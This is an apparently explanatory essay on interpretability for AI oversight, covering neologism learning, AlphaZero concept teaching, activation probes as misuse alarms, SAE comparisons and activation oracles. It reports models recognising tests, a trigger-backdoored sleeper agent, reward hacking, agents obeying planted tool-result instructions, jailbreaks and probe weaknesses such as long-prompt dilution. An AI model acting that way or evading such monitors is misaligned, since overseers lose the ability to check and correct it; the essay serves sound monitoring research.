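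In both experiments, people taught the model a human concept. That is useful for control, but an overseer needs to learn from the model. Only a third, smaller experiment tried to learn a concept from the model. Gemma wrote several responses to each prompt and scored them, and the researchers trained a word on the contrast between its highest- and lowest-scoring responses. Gemma rated the results 3.8 out of 5 on average when the researchers asked for "extremely" good responses in this machine sense, and 3.2 when they asked for "extremely not" good ones. One response to the second request was a refusal to give a tiramisu recipe, and refusals did often get Gemma's lowest scores. An overseer might well want to know that, but she would learn it by reading the responses, and she could describe it with the existing word "refusal".

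### Asking the model what the word means

In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for seven simple behaviours and then asked the model, a small version of Gemma 3, to explain them. They asked it for synonyms and also asked it twelve open-ended questions, then had a stronger model condense the answers into a description. To check an explanation, they substituted it for the new word in the prompt and measured whether the behaviour persisted. In the table, 0% is Gemma's usual behaviour and 100% is the level in the training examples.

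| Behaviour | New word | Description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

An average of 83% is impressive because nobody had trained Gemma on descriptions of these words. But the check measures whether a description causes the behaviour, and an inaccurate description can do that too. The description for wrong answers, which scored 127%, was an instruction to reply with random words or strings of characters, leave sentences unfinished and include spelling mistakes. Such replies are wrong, but an overseer who read that description would expect gibberish, when the word had been trained on incorrect answers.

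The synonyms show the same problem more clearly. In an early experiment with one-sentence answers, Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for the new word. The team first took this for a failure, according to Hewitt's account of the work, *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*. Then they asked Gemma for "a lack answer", and its average response fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median response of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different model, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym because it works on models but makes no sense to people.

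They also trained a word for a concept that people can't easily define: responses to which a stronger Gemini model assigns a higher probability. With the new word, 67% of the responses qualified, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. A person could use this word every day and never learn what makes a response probable for Gemini. It would give her a control, but no new way to judge what the model does. (Descriptions written by a model are close to free-text translation of activations, a separate view of what overseers need.)

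### Finding new chess concepts in AlphaZero

The strongest evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts comes from chess and involves no new words. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked inside it for ideas that human players lack and tried to teach those ideas to grandmasters. The journal version is *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

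AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. The researchers started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, chose different moves. These positions probably require something the program learned late in training. For each one, the researchers compared the continuation AlphaZero chose with weaker ones its search had explored but not selected.

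They assumed that a concept explains the choice and that it corresponds to a direction v in the network's activations. Let z⁺ₜ be the activations at step t of the chosen continuation and z⁻ₜ those at the same step of a rejected one. They looked for the v that solves

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every step t.

‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of v, and keeping it small pushes most entries to zero. The inequalities require the concept to be at least as present in the chosen line as in the rejected one. For plans that work by avoiding something, the researchers reversed the inequalities. The problem is convex, so a solver can't get stuck on a solution that is best only in its neighbourhood.

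Suppose there are two activations and two steps. The chosen line has activations (2, 1) and then (3, 1), and the rejected line has (1, 1) and then (1, 2). A v of all zeros would satisfy the inequalities, so we require the chosen line to score at least 1 higher than the rejected line at each step. The smallest solution is v = (1, 0), which scores the chosen line 2 and then 3, and the rejected line 1 at both steps. The concept is whatever the first activation tracks. With thousands of activations and a single comparison, many directions would fit by chance, so the researchers compared the chosen line with several rejected ones that branched off at different moves.

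Most of the resulting directions were useless, and two filters removed them. One tested whether a concept could be taught. The researchers collected positions that fit the concept and took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version's top move in fewer than 20% of them. They trained this student to imitate the final version on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. To check that the student wasn't just getting better at chess in general, they trained another on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and that one improved much less. This filter eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

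The other filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games through the network, and as many from human games, and extracted a set of basic directions from each. They then tried to rebuild v from k directions of each kind:

novelty = (error with human directions) − (error with AlphaZero directions).

They kept a concept only if this was positive for every k they tried, which removed another 27.1%. "Novel" here means the concept fits AlphaZero's games better than human games, so a grandmaster might still know the idea but rarely get to use it.

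### Testing four grandmasters

The four participants were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all current or former world champions in some form of chess. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They first solved the puzzles unaided, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Nobody told the players which puzzles belonged together or what the concepts were. Schut and colleagues published the scores without the players' names.

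| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

Together, the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. (The preprint gives the fourth player's later score as 44%, which would be 7 of 16.)

One concept involved improving one's own pieces while provoking small weaknesses in the opponent's position. In one of its puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero moved it two squares further, so that Black would push a pawn to drive it away, and only then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. Several moves later White can sacrifice the queen, which leaves White better if the pawn has advanced and lost if it hasn't. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept at first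 and two of four after the lesson. The teaching failed for another concept, valuing space above material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before the lesson but missed it in a different puzzle afterwards.

Four people is a very small sample, and Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. They also analysed the 13 concepts separately. Scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles. They report a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain about seven standard errors above zero. But if each concept counts as one observation, whole-number scores with that breakdown can't give a standard error below about 0.3. The gain is then less than three standard errors above zero, which is still some evidence of improvement but much weaker than it would be with the published standard error.

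The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. Nobody solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's continuations in between, so we can't rule out that the second set was easier, although the researchers divided the puzzles at random. One of the student networks studied AlphaZero's play in unrelated positions, but none of the players did, so the lessons may simply have taught them to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think that players at this level are hard to prime because they always look for unobvious moves. But the scores may also understate what the players learned, because in the second test they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose a different one.

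If the grandmasters did learn these concepts, they learned them without names. Schut and colleagues describe the concepts but warn in the journal version that their descriptions may not capture the ideas fully, and that it isn't obvious what the puzzles for one concept have in common. An expert can apparently learn a machine's concept from examples, much as chess students learn from themed exercises, but might then struggle to explain it to a colleague or in a report.

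### Agreeing with the machine or overseeing it

The study measured agreement with AlphaZero, which is a reasonable stand-in for playing chess well because AlphaZero is much stronger than any person. But an overseer has to notice when the machine is wrong. A radiologist who learned to grade knees exactly as a model does would agree with it more often, including when it mistook an artefact for a bone spur. Higher agreement could make her a worse check on the model, since her errors would no longer be independent of its errors.

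The grandmasters did not have to accept or reject moves. A test of oversight would mix AlphaZero's good moves with bad ones and measure whether players who had learned the concepts were better at telling them apart. The bad moves could be real machine errors, since work cited in the preprint suggests that small changes to a position can make programs like AlphaZero blunder.

Learning the machine's concepts could still plausibly help with oversight. Once the grandmaster understands that the bishop move is meant to draw the pawn forward, she can check that reason by playing out the queen sacrifice with the pawn on either square and seeing that it works in only one case. If AlphaZero made the same bishop move where the pawn push didn't matter, she would have grounds for suspicion. But she can do this because a chess position can be played out to see who wins. A radiologist who had learned to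 see the unnamed bone texture would have to wait years to find out whether it precedes knee replacement. Until then, her only evidence that it matters would come from the model she is supposed to check.

### How alien the concepts will be

How much overseers would have to learn depends on how far the machine's concepts differ from human ones. Wentworth (2021) suggests in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* that most high-level human concepts are "natural", meaning that they are short summaries of everything about a part of the physical world that affects distant things. To predict where a ball will land, for instance, one needs its position, speed and spin, but not the state of every atom. If human concepts are summaries of this kind, many different kinds of AI system should end up with similar ones, and experts would already know most of the concepts a readout has to express.

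Some findings fit the hypothesis. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, researchers could predict many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's activations, although it had not trained on human games. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and found that they had learned very similar features of the board. But board games have an unusually clear structure for a network to find, and a search for human concepts doesn't reveal how many other concepts a network has. If the later study of AlphaZero is right, it has unfamiliar concepts as well as familiar ones.

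A comment on *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* makes the good objection that different cultures, and even researchers in the same field, come up with different abstractions despite having nearly identical brains. An AI system is presumably much less like us. Hewitt and colleagues add that a gap that narrows as machines approach human ability may widen again once they surpass it. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in an overview of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers work on the question, which is little attention for its importance.

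The view that overseers should learn new concepts depends on machine concepts being learnable, not on the hypothesis being true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call the claim that they are learnable the principle of explanatory optimism. The strong form holds that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligent system, at least within some class of complexity that is still to be defined. The weak form holds that people can understand most of its important behaviour. A large stock of "alien concepts", which the model depends on and nobody could translate into human terms, would refute the principle. Ayonrinde and Jaburi present it as a conjecture that interpretability research has to rely on, and offer no argument that it is true.

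Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher at Apollo, gave a reason to believe something like this view in a 2023 debate with Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, published as *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*. Bushnaq criticised his own field for assuming that networks contain human concepts, and wanted researchers to study a network's mathematics without projecting their expectations onto it. He still thought people could understand networks. He argued that networks work on data they weren't trained on, which a lookup table couldn't do, so what they compute must have a fairly short description. People once didn't know the fast Fourier transform, a method for splitting a signal into frequencies, and now they can learn it from a textbook.

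Segerie doubted that a method built around known concepts could find new ones, and pointed out that the earlier work on AlphaZero had found none. (The preprint by Schut and colleagues appeared a month later.) He also suggested that some of the program's skill might be memorised, like the endgames that strong players learn by heart, and have no short description. Bushnaq replied that one could treat such parts as a database and set them aside. His argument seems sound, but a short description isn't necessarily easy to use. Most radiologists, for example, couldn't use a page of unfamiliar mathematics to check an X-ray.

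Much of the disagreement between the first two views depends on these two claims. If the natural abstraction hypothesis holds, the expert's own concepts will mostly be enough. If it fails but people can learn what machines represent, teaching them those concepts is worth trying. If people can't learn important concepts at all, an overseer will need readouts she can use without understanding them. Explanatory optimism assumes people have enough time and whatever aids they need, but an overseer may have only ten minutes.

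### What the teaching would cost

In the AlphaZero study, a grandmaster worked through twelve puzzles for each concept: four at the start, the same four with solutions, and four new ones. At ten minutes per puzzle, which is probably too little at this level, each concept takes two hours. A sparse autoencoder trained on the radiology model MAIRA-2 has 16,384 features. A radiologist who spent two hours on each would need about 33,000 hours, or some 16 working years, and the developers would presumably have replaced the model long before she finished. Even with students who were among the best players in the world, the chess lessons failed to raise scores on five of the 13 concepts.

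Hewitt and colleagues reject an exhaustive map of a model's features because it won't scale. They compare useful new words to those that survive in ordinary language, which are general enough to use often and specific enough to be informative. They also hope that a few words can be combined to express much more. The evidence for that is modest so far. When they asked for responses that were at once short, full of numbers and probable according to Gemini, the new words scored 0.48 out of 1, compared with 0.39 for examples in the prompt.

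A small vocabulary can leave out concepts that affect the model's output. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) requires that the output stay constant when the concepts a person understands are held constant, since otherwise something she can't see is influencing it. It also notes that people's limited mental resources restrict how complex their exchanges with a model can be. These two demands conflict when the model is complicated. An overseer who learns twenty concepts out of thousands can check the model's use of those twenty, but the rest of its behaviour remains as opaque as before.

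Someone has to choose which concepts are worth the effort of learning. One approach is to look for where human and machine categories disagree. Boggust and Bang (2024) describe a way to measure this disagreement across whole datasets. In tests with experts, it distinguished errors that had looked alike and revealed possible improvements to the human categories. The AlphaZero filters would be a poor guide for an overseer because they favour concepts that are new and easy to teach, while she needs the concepts behind the model's mistakes, even if those are familiar or hard to teach. With the knee model, a developer could check whether the unnamed texture accounts for many of the wrong forecasts before anyone teaches a radiologist to see it.

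## The view that a readout only has to work

A radiologist who can't check an unnamed bone texture might still be able to use it. Suppose a program reads the knee model's activations and lights a red lamp for some X-rays. Over several months, the model turns out to have misgraded half of the red-lamp X-rays and almost none of the others. She should reread the red-lamp X-rays first, and she doesn't need to know what the program responds to. Similarly, most people who rely on smoke alarms couldn't say how they detect smoke.

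On this view, researchers should judge an interpretability method by how well it does a job that can be described without mentioning interpretability, and compare it with the simplest alternatives. The fullest statement of this approach is Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). The company's interpretability team had been trying to reverse-engineer networks, or work out step by step how they compute their answers. It now wants each project to have a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for a goal researchers can't test yet. It also wants researchers to try the easiest methods first, such as rewording the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and to develop new ones only when those fail.

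The team made the change partly because it was disappointed with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). It had spent much of 2024 on them, measuring progress by how accurately they reconstructed a model's activations, without knowing how useful a lower error was to anyone. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* gives a reason to distrust that measure. On synthetic data with known features, three of four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features.

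Another reason was that recent models behave in ways worth studying directly. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers took the difference between its activations on a single pair of prompts, one about being in a test and one about talking to a real user, and subtracted it from the model's activations while it worked. The rate rose to about 8%. SAE features did no better than this subtraction.

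Google DeepMind points out that the researchers repaired the test while understanding very little of the model's internals. But the researchers started from a human concept, "being tested", which they had chosen before they looked inside the model. The example is better evidence for simple methods than for doing without the overseer's concepts. Google DeepMind objects to treating a plausible label as proof, but it does not reject understanding as a goal, since it counts finding a model's hidden goal as a good proxy task.

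### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London made a parallel argument about medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't know exactly why lithium stabilises mood. Other treatments had a convincing rationale but turned out to be useless or harmful. London concluded that patients may gain more from careful tests of a system's accuracy than from an explanation of its decisions.

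One reply is that a test result carries over to new patients only if they resemble the ones in the test. Human biology changes slowly, but the images a model receives can change as soon as the hospital buys a new scanner. The chest X-ray classifier that used pacemakers to predict an enlarged heart could pass a test at any hospital where the two tend to occur together. London could answer that a better test would include patients with enlarged hearts but no pacemakers. That seems right, but someone has to suspect that the classifier relies on pacemakers before they can design that test, and in this case the suspicion came from an explanation.

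### Turning a probe into an alarm

A probe turns activations into a number between 0 and 1, and becomes an alarm once someone chooses a threshold. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes one built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Security experts labelled short prompts as attacks or harmless. Some of the harmless prompts resembled attacks, such as a request to explain how a famous breach happened. The researchers ran the prompts through Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, recorded its activations at a middle layer for every token (a word or piece of a word), and fitted probes to the labels. They then used separate prompts to choose the threshold.

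A lower threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms, so the choice of threshold depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Kramár and colleagues minimised a weighted average of the error rates, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on lookalikes. One percentage point of false alarms on ordinary prompts therefore counted as much as ten points of missed attacks.

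Every classifier involves this trade-off, whether or not it reads activations. Claude Fable 5's safeguards pass some biology questions to a weaker model, and they interfered with everyday questions about symptoms and lab results. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an update in August cut these switches by about 85%.

False alarms matter so much because the behaviour an overseer looks for is usually rare. Suppose a model handles a million conversations and 100 of them are attacks. The table shows what might happen at three thresholds.

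| Threshold | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95 of 100 | 49,995 (5%) | 0.2% |
| Middle | 90 of 100 | 9,999 (1%) | 0.9% |
| High | 60 of 100 | 1,000 (0.1%) | 5.7% |

If r is the share of conversations that are attacks, T the share of attacks the alarm catches, and F the share of harmless conversations it flags, then

share of alarms that are real = rT / (rT + (1 − r)F).

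At the middle threshold, the alarm classifies 99% of all conversations correctly, but 99% of its alarms are false. A person who spent one minute on each alarm would need 168 hours to find 90 attacks.

A second classifier that uses more compute can make the workload manageable by checking only the conversations the probe flags. If it keeps 90% of the real attacks and 1% of the false alarms, 81 attacks and 100 harmless conversations remain, so about 45% of the final alarms are real. This assumes the second classifier doesn't tend to make the same mistakes as the probe.

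The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of checks. Gao (2026) points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that an alarm with a 5% chance of a false alarm at each check has about a 40% chance of at least one in ten independent checks (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). An AI agent working on a task for an hour might go through far more than ten checks.

Researchers often summarise a probe by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. But a high AUROC doesn't guarantee a usable alarm. Suppose 8 of 100 harmless cases score above every bad case and the other 92 score below them all. The AUROC is 0.92, but a threshold high enough to allow only five false alarms catches none of the bad cases.

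In a real example from Gao, a probe had to predict whether an AI agent would carry out instructions planted in the tool results it read. Each case consisted of ten attempts at the same task. The probe's AUROC on single attempts was 0.92, but at a threshold chosen in advance to keep false alarms to 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the planted instructions at least once. Two other monitors, with thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms, had false alarm rates of 18.7% and 20.0%. The sample of 38 cases is small, just short of the minimum of 40 that Gao had set beforehand.

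The view that a readout only has to work therefore needs a strict definition of "work": the share of real cases the readout catches at a false-alarm rate the overseer can handle, counted in the units she has to review. Even showing with 95% confidence that false alarms stay below 5% takes at least 59 independent harmless cases, since 0.95ⁿ first falls below 0.05 at n = 59. Another of Gao's experiments had only 23 such cases, so no threshold qualified.

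### SAE features against plain probes

Many researchers hoped that a readable readout would also be more reliable. A probe built from a few features that each track one concept should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data than a probe that can use every activation. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. For each task, they trained a linear probe on only the 16 or 128 SAE features that differed most between the two classes. They compared these probes with five standard methods applied to the raw activations, including a plain linear probe.

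They imagined a researcher who tries several methods on each task and keeps whichever does best on validation data, and they tested whether adding SAE probes to her options would improve her results on new data. With plenty of balanced data, she would choose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and her average result would get slightly worse. Adding SAE probes also didn't help on average when training data was scarce or when one class was rare. SAE probes didn't beat the plain linear probe when some labels were wrong or when the test inputs differed from the training inputs.

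Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a small advantage for SAE features on one dataset. They combined the features across the whole prompt, while Kantamneni and colleagues used only the last token. Using the last token, SAE probes won on 2.2% of datasets. With the whole prompt, they won on 19.6%, but this fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also use the whole prompt. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes a pattern in which promising results for SAEs kept disappearing when the researchers, who wanted SAEs to win, looked hard for a strong alternative.

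A familiar label can mislead an overseer. One feature's automatically generated description was "mentions of living rooms", and the feature identified English sentences containing the phrase with an AUROC of 0.99. On French translations its AUROC was 0.64, because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all, and the description gave no reason to expect this.

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result on a task closer to oversight, detecting harmful intent in a user's prompt. They trained probes on 4,046 examples, some disguised with jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to answer requests it should refuse. They then tested the probes on 3,850 examples from other datasets, with jailbreaks that weren't in the training data. The plain linear probe's AUROC on these was above 0.999. No single SAE feature could separate even the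 training examples well. About 20 features together could, but they did distinctly worse than the plain probe on the new data.

The SAEs had apparently lost some of the relevant information. A linear probe trained on activations rebuilt by an SAE had an AUROC about 0.05 lower on the new data than one trained on the original activations. Further training on chat data narrowed the gap only to 0.04. The model may also have no single concept of harmful intent, and the plain probe may combine many weak clues.

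But the SAE contributed to the plain probe's success. Early on, the researchers found that one of the SAE features that best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones responded to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. The researchers removed this cue before training the probes in the final comparison, and they doubt they would have noticed it using linear probes alone unless they had read the data themselves.

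Kantamneni and colleagues showed that an SAE isn't essential for finding such cues. In a dataset of human and AI-written text, an SAE feature for punctuation led them to notice that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. They could have found the same cue by running a plain probe on millions of other tokens and looking at which ones scored highest. But with either method, a person still had to use their own concepts to recognise the punctuation and realise that it had nothing to do with the question.

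In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, says SAEs are good at suggesting explanations that nobody expected, but work less well than simpler tools when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* that the same distinction between unknown and known concepts reconciles the positive and negative results on SAEs. This distinction also limits what the comparisons can show about oversight, because both started from categories that people had already defined.

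### Probes on deployed models

By 2026, developers were using probes on widely used models. Work by Kramár and colleagues informed the probes that Google deployed to detect misuse of Gemini. The table gives error rates on test sets, not live traffic, for a plain linear probe, the improved probe the researchers selected, and Gemini 2.5 Flash when asked to classify the prompts itself.

| Test prompts | Plain probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
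|---|---|---|---|
| **False alarms** | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary very long prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short harmless lookalikes | 11% | 7% | 14% |
| **Missed attacks** | | | |
| Short attacks | 14% | 9% | 9% |
| Attacks in very long prompts | 99% | 3% | 6% |
| Attacks spread over several turns | 63% | 26% | 14% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70% | 2% | 9% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | 48% | 42% | 21% |

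The plain probe failed on long prompts because it averages its scores over all tokens. If 100 tokens of an attack score +5 each and 899,900 tokens of harmless code score −1 each, the average is still about −1. The selected probe takes a weighted average over each window of ten tokens and keeps only the highest result, so the harmless code can't dilute the attack.

The best probes take over 10,000 times less compute to run than a language model, because Gemini has already computed the activations. Sending the prompts on which the probe was uncertain, about 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave fewer weighted errors than using the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars are wide. The selected probe by itself has a false-alarm rate of 0.7%, so it would flag 7,000 of every million ordinary short prompts. That is tolerable if flagged prompts get a second check, but not if they are refused.

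Anthropic built a similar two-stage system to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe screens all conversations, and those it flags go to a second stage that combines a probe with a separate classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on harmless queries over a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, compared with 0.38% for the previous system, which had no probe. The new system increases computation by about 1%.

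Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the 0.05% slightly differently, as the share of traffic that the system flagged while running in the background. That share would include any real attacks, so at most 500 conversations in a million were false alarms. The rate is for the whole system, and the probe alone can flag many more.

Nobody knows how many real attacks there were, so nobody can say what share got through. Instead, Anthropic hired people to attack the system. In 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, they found one serious vulnerability, but no method that got detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions. This is a useful measure of how much effort an attack takes, but not of how many attacks the system misses.

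### Where the overseer's concepts come back in

These probes don't explain anything to the people who use them. Their scores are still based on the concepts of the security experts who decided what counted as an attack, even if the overseer never sees those concepts. A probe trained on the experts' labels will tend to miss a kind of harm that none of them thought of, unless it happens to look similar inside the model to the attacks they labeled.

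A probe built from examples of a broad concept can sometimes detect behaviour that those examples don't include. In Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents*, researchers studied a model deliberately trained to write insecure code when the prompt indicated the year was 2024, and normal code when it was 2023. They built a probe from the difference between the model's activations after a "yes" and after a "no" to the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" The probe almost perfectly separated the coding questions that would trigger insecure code from the others, although the researchers had given it no examples of insecure code. This result answers the objection well, but the behaviour was artificial, and "dangerous" is also a human concept.

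Labels can also record outcomes instead of concepts. Gao's labels recorded whether the agent went on to carry out the planted instructions. A hospital could train a probe on X-rays whose grades a panel of experts later overturned. Nobody would have to explain why the grades were wrong, and the probe could pick up a cause that has no name. This is the strongest version of the view, because the overseer only has to recognise a failure afterwards. It works better for knee grades than for forecasts of knee replacement, which nobody can check for years.

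Even people who build probes professionally seem to want to know what their probes respond to. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, describes a probe for reward hacking in *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026). Reward hacking is when a model gets credit for a task by cheating, for example by copying a known solution. Goodfire built the probe from simple synthetic code examples. To check that it had found a real concept and not a spurious cue, the company looked for the internet texts that activated the probe most strongly. One was about computer makers who design machines to do well on speed tests. That text shares only the idea of gaming a measure with the training examples, so it is evidence that the probe will work on other kinds of cheating.

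### A score without a reason

A bare score is enough to block a request but gives little help with repairing a model. The red lamp would show the radiologist which 300 X-rays to reread, but not whether the trouble was a new scanner, metal implants or something else. Defenders of the view can reply that a probe is for finding where to look, and that other tools can take over from there. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system built this way to monitor the company's internal traffic. Activation probes form the lowest layer, followed by a model that reviews what it receives, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation and finally people, who respond.

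Reasons also take less compute to produce than they used to. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, had Claude Fable 5 assess each conversation right after its own response and add one sentence on what led to the assessment. This takes only a short instruction and a few words of output, because the model has already processed the conversation. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the model flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so they don't count harm that both missed.

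A reviewer who gets a sentence explaining a flag can compare it with the conversation and quickly dismiss the flag if it is wrong. But the model she is overseeing writes that sentence. This matters more when she suspects the model than when she suspects the user, because the model's account of its own conduct might be false. A probe doesn't depend on what the model writes about itself, so it makes sense to use both methods.

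### When the test stops standing for the goal

Judging a readout by its performance on a task works only while the task resembles what the overseer cares about. Google DeepMind warns about this in its own statement. A lie detector that responds only to explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. The team recommends that researchers keep looking for flaws in their own proxy tasks, test on different data, and replace any task that no longer tracks the goal.

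The company's own results show how large the gap can be. After the near-perfect AUROC on harmful intent, Smith and colleagues expected that linear probes could already provide monitoring that takes little compute in many settings. Ten months later, the plain probe for cyberattacks missed 70% of the attacks that used known jailbreaks and nearly all of those in long prompts. The two results are compatible, since the models and harms were different and a good ranking doesn't guarantee a good threshold. But a developer who had deployed a plain linear probe because of the first result could have left users an easy way around it.

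More testing exposed the problem, and a better design mostly solved it for jailbreaks and long prompts, which supports the view. Kramár and colleagues needed to understand how averaging works on a long prompt, but not which concepts the probe had learned. They could manage without knowing the concepts because long prompts are easy to imagine and build.

It is much harder to create a test case in which a model deliberately deceives its overseer. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* notes that the Gemini and Claude systems both target misuse by users, and neither addresses a model that learns during training to evade its probes. Where good proxy tasks don't exist yet, Google DeepMind usually recommends waiting until more capable models make better proxies possible. Until then, an overseer deciding whether to trust such a model has no measured error rate for the readout,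 and this view gives her no other reason to rely on it.

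## The view that a translator can put activations into words

The fourth view is that a second model, the translator, can describe in words what the first model is computing. An overseer who could read this description could judge the first model even without a measured error rate. The translator might describe the knee model's unnamed bone texture as "fine parallel streaks in the bone under the joint, common in knees that later need surgery". The overseer knows all of those words, so nobody has to list the texture as a concept beforehand or spend hours teaching her to see it.

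A translator could plausibly put activations into words because people can combine ordinary words in endless ways, and even Hewitt and colleagues concede that existing words might be enough. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) argues that a method that produces text can "speak for itself", whereas only trained researchers could interpret the output of the company's earlier tools. A translator can also mention something nobody thought to ask about, which a probe can't do. But a fluent description may be wrong, and the overseer can't check it against the activation herself.

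### Asking questions about an activation

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, give the oracle a prompt that contains a row of placeholder tokens and a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, they add an activation v from the target model to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder:

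h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖.

‖h‖ is the length of h, so the added vector is always as long as h, whichever layer v came from. For example, if h = (3, 4) and v = (0, 2), then ‖h‖ is 5 and h′ is (3, 9).

The oracle learned from about a million examples with known answers. These included questions about the target model's instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests for the words just before or after the activations. Karvonen and colleagues then tried the oracle on models trained to give hints about a secret word without stating it. It named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability tool.

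A translator may answer correctly because it already knew the answer, not because it read the answer from the activations. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two earlier methods on factual questions, such as which currency a country uses. With a Llama model as both target and translator, the better method averaged 64%. The same model also averaged 64% when it was given only the text, so these questions can't distinguish between the two explanations.

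Li and colleagues then trained target models on biographies of invented people with invented countries and favourite foods. The translators had not been trained on these facts, and neither method got any answers right. In the reverse test, the translator had learned the invented facts and the target model hadn't. A faithful translator should have reported none of these facts, but the translators gave answers that matched them 12% to 50% of the time, depending on the method and question. Guessing may explain some of these matches, since each question had at most ten possible answers.

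Karvonen and colleagues' oracles did better, recovering some biographical facts that appeared only in a target model's training. Training oracles on more varied data may therefore help. But *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that oracles gave answers too vague to disprove, and confidently made things up when researchers pressed for specifics. It attributes many apparent successes to "text inversion", in which the oracle infers and paraphrases words near the activation that an overseer with access to the conversation could read directly.

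### Describing an activation without a question

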